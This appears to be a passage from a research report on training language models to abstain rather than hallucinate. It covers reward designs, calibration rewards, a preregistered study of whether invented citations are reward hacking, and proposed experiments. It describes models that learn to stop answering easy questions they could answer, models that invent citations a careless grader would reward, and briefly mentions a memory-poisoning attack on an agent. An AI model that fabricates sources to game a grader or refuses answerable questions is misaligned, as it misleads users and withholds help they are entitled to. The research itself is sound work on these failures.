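The expected score from answering is (1 + λ)q − λ. The term β(v − v₀) is the pull back towards the starting model, whose value was v₀, and β sets its strength. Training multiplies both by P × (1 − P), where P is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. When a model has almost stopped answering, the learning signal and the pull back are therefore both very weak, even though developers often rely on that pull to stop a model from drifting too far.

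If training could adjust the model's behavior on each question separately, the model would still learn to answer easy questions and abstain on hard ones. But all questions share one network, so training on some questions changes how readily the model answers others. With a wrong-answer penalty of λ = 4.5, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 82%. Answering a question with a 25% chance of being right loses 3.1 points on average, while answering one with a 95% chance gains 0.7. If four-fifths of the questions are hard, answering everything loses about 2.4 points per question. Training therefore makes the model less likely to answer even the easy questions, which are too few and gain too little to offset the losses on hard ones.

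The average reward rises from −2.4 to zero while this happens, so a developer watching only the reward would see steady improvement.

In the models that Che and colleagues analyse, the collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, the questions share a signal with a limited range, and the model chooses between answering and abstaining during training.

GRPO can also change the penalty a developer chose. Suppose seven of eight attempts abstain and one answers. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The effective penalty is therefore 1, which puts the threshold at 50%. If the developer intended a threshold of 82%, training would still encourage the model to answer questions it has a 60% chance of getting right. He et al. encountered a more general form of this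 problem when their confidence targets had no effect.

### The collapse in two language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using short factual questions and the 82% threshold. They chose a mix of training questions that should trigger the collapse. On 80% of the questions, the models were right only 15–35% of the time, and on the other 20%, they were right at least 90% of the time. Each reply had to begin with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing. The training method omitted GRPO's flawed division by the standard deviation, so that division could not have caused the results.

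They then measured how often the 1.5B model answered 500 easy questions that were not in its training set. Its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, in all three runs. The model could still answer them correctly, and was right 94–97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer. In a paired run that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%, so the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

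The 7B model, which was trained in a single run, was more cautious from the start and answered only about half of the questions it could get right. Its answer rate also collapsed within ten steps, then stayed near 0.01% for roughly 6,000 steps before it began to recover. By the end, the median answer rate was back at 100%, but the average was 65%, so many easy questions still went unanswered.

TruthRL and a related method, TIAR, both reduced hallucination without this collapse. Che and colleagues point out that both used a penalty of 1, so nothing changed when GRPO replaced the penalty. They also suggest that answering everything may not have lost points on those training questions. The second explanation is doubtful for TruthRL, because its starting models gave more wrong answers than right ones when tested from memory, yet the ternary-trained Llama still answered about half the questions.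 A penalty of 1 also doesn't always prevent collapse, since Gao and colleagues used it in the run that ended in total abstention.

TruthRL's models could reason first and then refuse in their own words. Che and colleagues instead had the model choose whether to answer or refuse with its first word, and they have not tested free-form refusals. Their experiments show that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but not how often it would happen in ordinary training.

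### A threshold that stays at one half

Pan and colleagues, who developed TIAR, object that the ternary reward sets the same threshold for answering every question, a one-half chance of being right. TIAR estimates the model's chance of being right, p, from the share of right answers among its attempts at the question that did not abstain, and sets the reward for abstaining to 1 − 2p. That reward is +1 if every answer is wrong, 0 if half are right and −1 if all are right.

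Putting this value directly into the reward can reduce the advantage of right answers. In a group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, raising the reward for abstaining also raises the group's average, and the right answer's advantage falls from 2.12 to 1.54. In Pan and colleagues' test, this version lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. TIAR instead calculates the ordinary ternary advantages first and then adds 1 − 2p to those of the abstentions. In the example, this raises the abstentions' advantage from 0.71 to 1.37 and leaves the right answer's at 2.12.

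But this doesn't move the threshold. The added amount is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is above it, so it has the same sign as the advantage it adjusts. TIAR makes the existing updates larger without changing their direction, which might speed up learning but can't produce a model that answers only when it is 90% sure.

The measured benefit is also small. Pan and colleagues' abstention score combines how many unanswerable questions a model declines with how many of its abstentions are justified. With Llama-3.1-8B, TIAR beat the ternary reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions, but chance alone would produce at least that many wins 36% of the time. With Qwen3-8B, TIAR raised the score by up to 1.1 points on four of the six sets reported in detail, but lowered it by 0.7 on another and by 5.9 on the sixth.

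### Training confidence instead of abstention

Another approach requires the model to answer every question during training and state its probability of being right. An application can then hide any answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. For this to work, the reward must be a proper scoring rule, a formula under which honest probabilities score best.

The Brier score is a common one. It charges the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected charge is:

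- p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²

When p is 0.7, stating 0.7 costs 0.21 on average, while stating 0.5 costs 0.25 and claiming certainty costs 0.30.

With the Brier score alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) avoid this by giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracting the Brier score. They call this method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). A model that states its true chance p of being right earns p² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

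Not every proper scoring rule works here. The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors so heavily that a model with a 50% chance of being right would average −0.19 points if it reported its true confidence. It could get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on either HotpotQA or mathematics. They removed some relevant paragraphs from many HotpotQA examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Calibration errors are in percentage points.

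| Training subject | Reward | Accuracy on that subject | Calibration error | Accuracy on other subjects | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (starting model) | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| HotpotQA | Binary | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |
| Mathematics | None (starting model) | 56.1% | 39 | 47.8% | 45 |
| Mathematics | Binary | 72.9% | 26 | 52.5% | 49 |
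| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 10 | 50.9% | 25 |

The binary reward improved calibration on the training subject, because the model became more accurate while remaining overconfident, but worsened it on other subjects. RLCR led to much better calibration on all subjects, with accuracy less than 1 point lower on the training subject.

RLCR's prompt also told the model to analyse its uncertainty, but the reward mattered more. When Damani and colleagues gave the binary-trained model the same instruction, its calibration error on HotpotQA was still 34 points. The RLCR model's error was only 9 points without the uncertainty analysis.

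In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found a larger loss of accuracy when they tested RLCR on three models trained on mathematics. Compared with the binary reward, RLCR lowered accuracy on mathematics by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 for a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. Their own method, which also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning, reduced the loss to between 0.3 and 2.8 points and had lower calibration errors.

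### Why a confidence report can avoid the collapse

No factor like P × (1 − P) applies to a stated confidence. In Che and colleagues' analysis, the Brier score pushes the stated confidence towards the true chance of being right, in proportion to the difference between them, even when the model is far too cautious. They recommend making the reward for a right answer larger than the maximum Brier penalty. With RLCR's equal weights, raising the chance of being right from 0% to 5% gains only 0.0025 points, so there is little reward for improving on very hard questions. Doubling the reward for right answers raises the gain to 0.0525.

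With this version, the 1.5B model's confidence cleared the 82% threshold on 47% of questions at first and about 80% later, while accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7B model ended at 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. In these runs, a small added component read the confidence from the model's hidden state, so the results don't show that a confidence score the model writes itself would work as well.

This approach changes more than the reward. The model never learns to say "I don't know". Instead, the application uses a rule afterwards to decide when to abstain. One model can then be used with different thresholds, but the rule is only as reliable as the model's confidence estimates. On subjects outside mathematics, Lee and Lee's RLCR version of Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 20 points and an AUROC of 0.54, so a threshold would have hidden right answers almost as often as wrong ones.

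### Did rewarding efficiency increase abstention?

The incentive account would have a problem if abstention rose under a reward that gave it no credit. At first sight, that happened in an experiment by Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They noticed that reasoning models identified missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept going. Their reward discourages this:

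- reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × share of the reasoning after the model first notices missing information

A model that notices the problem in its tenth sentence earns a reward of 0.63 if it abstains at the end of 40 sentences, and 0.92 if it stops after 12.

After training with this reward, four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters abstained more often on unanswerable questions, and their reasoning was 44% shorter on average. But the accuracy term counts abstention as correct on unanswerable questions, which made up about 60% of the training set. A version with only the accuracy term also increased abstention, so the efficiency term mainly saved computation. The accuracy-only version lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 2 points, compared with 3 for the full reward and 9 for a simple length penalty.

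The experiment is therefore consistent with the incentive account. It resembles the "hallucination tax" remedy, in which models learned to abstain once the answer key gave credit for it. Most of the questions lacked information that anyone would need to answer them, and the prompt warned the models about this, so we can infer little from the results about gaps in a model's own knowledge.

### What the failures mean for the incentive account

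Kalai and colleagues identify the reply that scores best. In these experiments, the model's behaviour after training also depended on the batch size, the other questions in the training set and how often the model already abstained. Inferring a model's behaviour from its reward alone is therefore risky.

The KARL run that began with a purely binary stage also shows that a reward can cause the loss of abstention even if changing the reward later doesn't bring abstention back. The binary reward eliminated abstentions, and the later reward restored none.

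### Abstention on untrained subjects

Gao and colleagues trained only on NaturalQuestions, but the change carried over to other subjects. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's right and wrong answers as percentages of all questions. BioASQ covers biomedicine, ARC-Challenge covers science with multiple-choice questions, GSM8K covers grade-school mathematics, and BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks.

| Test | Right, before | Right, ternary | Right, KARL | Wrong, before | Wrong, ternary | Wrong, KARL |
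|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71.6 | 61.4 | 67.9 | 27.1 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| BioASQ | 55.8 | 39.0 | 57.7 | 43.9 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.7 | 71.9 | 80.0 | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| GSM8K | 83.7 | 85.5 | 86.1 | 15.8 | 11.5 | 12.6 |
| BBH | 64.3 | 53.4 | 62.5 | 33.6 | 18.5 | 26.2 |

Errors fell on every test, and fell most on factual questions. The ternary reward reduced right answers by 10 to 17 points on four of the five tests, while KARL reduced them by less than 4 points on any test. The effect was weaker for Qwen, whose errors on BBH fell by only 2 points with KARL.

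Supervised fine-tuning transferred much worse. Gao and colleagues also trained Llama to imitate "I don't know" responses to questions it had failed. The trained model then abstained on 88% of ARC-Challenge questions, while the starting model had answered 82% of the benchmark correctly.

A model that abstains can still get as many answers right if training also makes it more accurate. On the MATH benchmark, Huang and colleagues' version of Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 16.5% of the problems and got 50.9% right. The ordinary instruction-tuned model got 49.8% right and never abstained.

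### Would users and leaderboards accept it?

On NaturalQuestions, the Llama model trained with KARL gives 13.6 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the one trained with the binary reward, but also 27 fewer wrong ones. It is the better model if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right answer does good. For the Llama model trained with the ternary reward to be better than the binary-trained one, a wrong answer would have to do at least about two-thirds as much harm. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would still rank the binary-trained model first by a wide margin.

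Even a modest penalty can change such rankings. Che and colleagues rescored published results and found that a model with 16% right answers overtakes one with 39% once the penalty for each error exceeds about 0.83 points. Artificial Analysis has given guessing a small weight in its main index, and Google's Gemini 4 models, which abstain heavily, have done well there. That suggests heavy abstention doesn't have to ruin a model's ranking, at least when the model also has broad knowledge.

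There is less evidence about how users would react. None of these experiments measured whether people would keep using an assistant that declined 41% of their factual questions, as KARL's Llama did. Zhou and colleagues found a bias against uncertain language in preference data, which suggests that some would object. Someone who can easily search the web may mind less, and a company that has to pay for mistakes may prefer the cautious model.

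Having the model report its confidence would reduce the conflict with accuracy leaderboards, because it would still answer every question and lose no points for expressing doubt. Damani and colleagues' model, trained to report its confidence, scored 62.1% on HotpotQA, against 63.0% for the model trained with binary rewards. A quiz app could show every answer, while a medical service could show only those with confidence above 90%. The service would still have to check that answers given 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time on medical questions, since calibration was much worse on subjects outside the training set.

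## What experiments could tell the causes apart?

An experiment can separate the four causes only where they predict different results. Researchers can change the reward, the facts available to a model, its information about its own accuracy, or the length and soundness of its reasoning. The table shows how each change should affect a model's wrong answers if a single cause produced most of them. These predictions are this report's own, based on the accounts in earlier sections.

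| Main cause | Reward abstention above a wrong answer | Supply the missing facts | Tell the model how often it is right on such questions | Shorten the chain or correct its errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading incentives | Most become abstentions, and most right answers survive | Most become right answers, but the model still guesses on any remaining gaps | Little change while abstention earns nothing | Little change |
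| Knowledge gaps | Some become abstentions, but none become right answers | Most become right answers | Some become abstentions, but none become right answers | Little change |
| Poor self-knowledge | The model abstains on right and wrong answers alike | Most become right answers | Most become abstentions, if abstention pays | Little change |
| Compounding error | Some become abstentions, if the model notices its mistake | Little change, because the model already knew the facts | Some become abstentions, if abstention pays | Most become right answers |

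Few of these results would identify a cause on their own. Supplying the facts should help in the first three rows, because a model that has the right answer doesn't need to guess. A better reward can lead a model to abstain whether or not the old reward taught it to guess. It therefore matters whether correct answers or abstentions replace the wrong answers, and whether two changes achieve more together than separately.

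Most existing experiments make only one of these changes. TruthRL, for example, varies the reward, while TrapQA, by Hu and colleagues, uses paired questions to check whether a model knew the facts it failed to use.

### A preregistered study of invented citations

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate the effect of incentives from that of missing knowledge without changing the reward. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. An invented citation looks as good as a real one to a grader who doesn't check sources, so training might reward models for inventing citations. Naboulsi preregistered the study, publishing his hypotheses and planned analysis before testing any models.

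He wrote 900 questions about US federal court cases, academic research and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third were about real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and a third asked for works that don't exist. For the last group, he searched several databases to rule out close matches.

The twelve models were checkpoints, or saved versions, from the training of two Llama 3.1 models and one OLMo 2 model. Each series had a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, one after preference training, and the final release. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 replies:

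- the question alone
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations
- the question with a note that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation
- the question with a request for a long, detailed answer, without mentioning sources

A reply counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was invented. A reply without citations counted as honest. The table shows the percentage of fabricated replies across all questions and prompts.

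| Series | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.4 | 35.6 | 51.1 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 9.0 | 28.5 | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| OLMo 2, 13B | 3.3 | 34.1 | 49.4 | 48.9 |

On obscure works, Naboulsi's statistical model puts the rise at 4.8% to 56.7%. In each series, 60–68% of the overall rise came during supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, and nearly all the rest came during preference training. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, changed the rate by less than 2 points, so it can't have caused much of the invention in these models, although preference training may have rewarded it.

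The rise in invented citations is also weaker evidence of carelessness than it appears. For two of the three series, training mainly changed how often the model cited a source at all. Base models rarely cite anything. The OLMo base model gave a citation in 5% of its replies, compared with 76% for the final release. Among replies with a checkable citation, the share with an invented one was about 64% for both. That share also stayed the same for the larger Llama series, at about 48%, but rose from 44% to 66% for the smaller one.

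### What the prompts changed

Changing the prompt had large effects on the same models. In models with any training beyond the base stage, asking for sources raised the estimated share of fabricated replies from 34.2% to 73.7%. Asking for a long answer raised it only to about 45%, so length can't explain most of the effect of asking for sources.

In the three base models, asking for sources lowered the rate from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because the models stopped citing. But not all base models respond this way. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, whose rate rose from 48% to 72%.

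The next table shows the percentage of fabricated replies for all twelve original checkpoints together.

| Works | Question alone | Asked for sources | Told that uncertainty is better | Asked for a long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16.2 | 44.9 | 11.4 | 13.8 |
| Obscure | 29.4 | 50.9 | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| Nonexistent | 55.0 | 60.8 | 13.9 | 68.1 |

The note about uncertainty reduced invention by about three-quarters on obscure and nonexistent works, but by less than a third on well-known ones. The models therefore seem to have had some usable information about their own reliability. But the note also reduced the share of all replies that cited sources and invented none, from about 34% to about 21%.

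A probe of the smaller Llama model's final release also separated invented citations from real ones on new questions, with an AUROC of 0.89. The probe read the hidden states while the model was writing the citation, so the result doesn't show that the model could have detected the problem before writing it.

The exact percentages are uncertain. A language model with web search judged most of the citations, and Naboulsi alone checked 150 by hand. The system had caught 78% of the invented ones, but about a fifth of those it labelled invented were not. The original plan was to accept every citation that the databases confirmed. Naboulsi then found that 8 out of 20 such citations were invented, so he had the language model recheck those that could affect the results. Without that correction, asking for sources still raises the rate from 31.7% to 57.2%.

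### Why reward hacking remains unproven

Naboulsi concludes that invented citations are "possibly, but not proven" a form of reward hacking. He compared versions of models that other people had trained, with different data and methods at each stage, and never varied the reward himself. Fine-tuning could instead have taught the models to follow instructions, and a model that follows instructions but can't check its sources will invent some when asked for two sources.

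He also tested whether a careless grader would reward the behaviour. He trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, with no information about which were real. It preferred the final OLMo release to the base model in 86% of pairs. When both replies had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, so the model was mainly rewarding the number of citations. The experiment shows how a reward could encourage invented citations, but not that the rewards used to train these models did.

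Naboulsi's main prediction about training also failed. He expected fabrication to rise fastest on obscure works, where a real source exists but the model probably can't recall it. The odds of a fabricated reply rose by a factor of 2.4 per stage on well-known works. The factor for obscure works was only 1.09 times that for well-known works, a difference that could easily be chance, and the factor for nonexistent works was 0.70 times that for well-known works.

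The plan called for 23 checkpoints, but the study used only 12, which gave it a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had specified. With the three added checkpoints, that chance rose to 83%, but the estimate for obscure works fell to 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.01). A much faster rise on obscure works is therefore unlikely, at least in these models.

### Did the incentive account predict the missing pattern?

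Naboulsi acknowledges that the failed prediction doesn't follow from the work of Kalai and colleagues. Their proof that abstaining never raises the expected score under binary grading applies to well-known and obscure works alike. If anything, the GRPO arithmetic implies that abstention should disappear first on questions a model sometimes gets right.

Naboulsi was also testing a different incentive, one that depends on graders not checking citations. Under binary grading, an invented citation earns no more credit than an abstention if the grader checks it. If graders never check, an invented citation earns the same reward on every subject, so there is again no reason to expect a faster rise on obscure works. The prediction makes more sense if graders recognise famous works but can't judge obscure ones. The study didn't measure whether graders could judge the obscure ones.

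Even if the pattern had appeared, it would have been weak evidence for incentives, because anything that makes a model guess more could make errors rise faster on obscure works. Suppose a model lacks the answer to 30% of questions about well-known works and 90% of those about obscure ones. If fine-tuning raises its guess rate on those questions from 10% to 80%, errors rise from 3% to 24% on well-known works and from 9% to 72% on obscure ones. The odds of an error increase about tenfold in the first case and 26-fold in the second.

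One possible reason the rise wasn't faster is that the well-known works were a poor comparison. A model might remember a famous paper but not a second one to go with it, so asking for two sources would leave it one short in a way the bare question wouldn't. Without any instruction, models invented citations almost twice as often on obscure works as on well-known ones. When asked for sources, they invented them only slightly more often on obscure works.

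### The test that a survey found missing

In an October 2026 survey, Yu and colleagues grade the evidence for five possible causes of reasoning errors and name the experiment still needed for each. They cover 312 papers and reports available by the end of August. A grade of "supported synthesis" means findings from several studies fit together, while "direct" means an experiment has tested the link itself.

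| Hypothesis | Evidence | Experiment still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked claims accumulate | Limited or mixed | Start from the same reasoning and vary the number of unchecked claims, the checking and the stopping point |
| Rewards favour answering | Supported synthesis, with some limited reward experiments | Randomize reward arms from one base checkpoint |
| Relevance outweighs evidence | Limited or mixed | Vary relevance and support separately, in matched wording |
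| Models reuse errors | Direct, but in a single setting | Plant true, unsupported and false premises, and vary the chance of repair |
| Uncertainty changes what a model does | Supported synthesis, with limited evidence that it carries over to new settings | Change only the signal of uncertainty |

The direct evidence that models reuse errors comes from an attack that placed forged reasoning in an AI agent's memory. The attack shows that models can reuse errors, but not how often they do so without an attacker. None of the five hypotheses covers knowledge gaps, so the grades can't rank all four causes.

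To test the second hypothesis, Yu and colleagues want every arm to use the same data, training budget, optimization and evaluation, with several random seeds. Researchers would measure false answers, useful answers and unnecessary abstentions on the same questions. TruthRL and similar experiments meet some of these conditions but lack repeated runs on a model that reasons at length.

Changing only the reward is hard. If one reward leads to longer chains of reasoning, two arms with the same number of training steps will use different amounts of computation. If the researchers equalise computation instead, one model will see fewer questions. Using the same optimizer in both arms can also cause trouble, since He and colleagues found that GRPO can cancel the effect of a penalty's size. Careful researchers would report results at equal steps and at equal computation, and check that the penalties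 affect training.

### A fuller design

Randomly assigning rewards in training could show how many errors a reward adds or removes, but not why the other errors remain. This report proposes an experiment that combines random assignment with planted facts, truthful hints about accuracy and planted errors. Yu and colleagues suggest two separate tests that resemble the hints and the planted errors.

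To control what the model knows, the researchers would continue its pretraining on text about several thousand invented people. Each person's birthday would appear 0, 1, 10 or 100 times in varied wording, with the number chosen at random. Some people whose birthdays never appear would be mentioned often, because a familiar name can make a model answer even when it doesn't know the answer. The researchers would then make the model answer every question several times to check which birthdays it remembers, since it may not remember all the ones it has seen.

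A short round of fine-tuning would teach the model to abstain on perhaps 30% of the questions it can't answer, so that training with either reward could change how often it abstains. Each copy of this model would then train with one of the two rewards. The test questions would be about different people from those in the training questions, so that reinforcement learning couldn't teach the test answers.

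The hints would provide information about its own accuracy that the model may lack. A prompt might include the sentence, "You answer about 10% of questions like this one correctly." The researchers would measure that figure by asking the model about other people whose birthdays had appeared equally often. Half of the training questions would also include hints, so that the model could learn to rely on them.

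A hint might make the model more cautious just because it sounds like a warning. To check for this, some prompts would instead give the model its average accuracy over all questions, which is equally true but doesn't help it distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. If both kinds of hint had the same effect, the model would be responding to the warning rather than the information.

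Researchers could also alter the model's confidence directly, as Kumaran and colleagues did by changing hidden states. But this may change more than confidence, since they attributed 67% of the effect on abstention to changed confidence and 26% to a change in how the model acted on it. A written hint is easier to interpret because researchers know exactly what information they added.

To test the effect of planted errors, the researchers would use questions with several steps, such as how many days separate the birthdays of two invented people. They would use only questions for which the model knew all the facts. After the first step, they would stop the model and make it continue from either a correct version of that step or a wrong one taken from its own failed attempts. Both versions interrupt the model, so any difference in the final answers would come from the error. The researchers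 could also vary how much room the model has left to correct the error.

Planting an error in a reasoning chain measures how much harm the error does, so researchers would also have to count how often errors occur in ordinary chains. Suppose 10% of chains contain a similar mistake, and planting one raises the chance of a wrong answer by 30 percentage points. Compounding would then account for about 3 wrong answers per 100 questions.

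This factorial design tests the changes in combination as well as separately. Only the reward needs separate training runs, because the other conditions can vary from question to question. Five runs for each reward would make ten in total. If the guess rate typically varied by 5 points between runs with the same reward, the standard error of the difference between the two rewards would be about 3 points. The experiment could then reliably detect a difference of 10 points but not one of 3. Adding thousands more test questions wouldn't fix this, because it wouldn't reduce the variation between runs.

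### How to read the results

Suppose that the model gives these numbers of wrong answers to 100 questions. All the numbers are invented.

| Reward | No hint | Truthful hint |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 50 | 45 |
| Ternary | 30 | 5 |

The new reward alone removes 20 errors, the hints alone remove 5, and the two together remove 45. If the reward and the hints remove different errors when used alone, they account for 25 of the 45, and the other 20 disappear only when the model has both a reason to abstain and the information to know when. If the 5 errors removed by the hints are among the 20 removed by the reward, then 25 errors disappear only with both changes. Comparing the answers question by question would show how much the two groups overlap.

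With these numbers, the effect of the reward depends on what the model knows about its own accuracy. Changing the reward removes 20 errors without hints and 40 with them. Hints remove 5 errors under the binary reward and 25 under the ternary one. Researchers who changed only the reward would see 40% of the errors disappear and might attribute the rest to other causes, even though 20 of the remaining errors also depended partly on the reward.

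Other results would point to different causes. If the ternary reward left 30 errors with or without hints, the hints would have given the model no useful new information. If the four error counts were 50, 45, 48 and 43, the reward would matter little. The count of right answers is also essential. If right answers fell from 45 to 30 under the ternary reward alone, but only to 43 when the model also had hints, poor self-knowledge would be making the model abstain on questions it could answer.

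The planted facts would show how the reward's effect depends on how well the model knows a fact. If the binary reward raised the guess rate equally for birthdays seen 0 and 10 times, the model would have learned a general habit of answering, even for birthdays it had never seen. If abstention disappeared only on partly learned birthdays, that would support the narrower prediction from the GRPO arithmetic. Testing the model both before and after reinforcement learning would show how many errors the binary reward added.

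This experiment would test only the effect of rewards during training. To test whether leaderboards also influence which models developers choose, researchers could show several teams the same candidate models and randomly assign each team to see either plain accuracy or a score that penalises wrong answers. If the teams that saw accuracy chose models that guess more, the scores would have influenced their decisions. A real company would also consider cost, speed and its competitors, so the effect on actual releases could be smaller.
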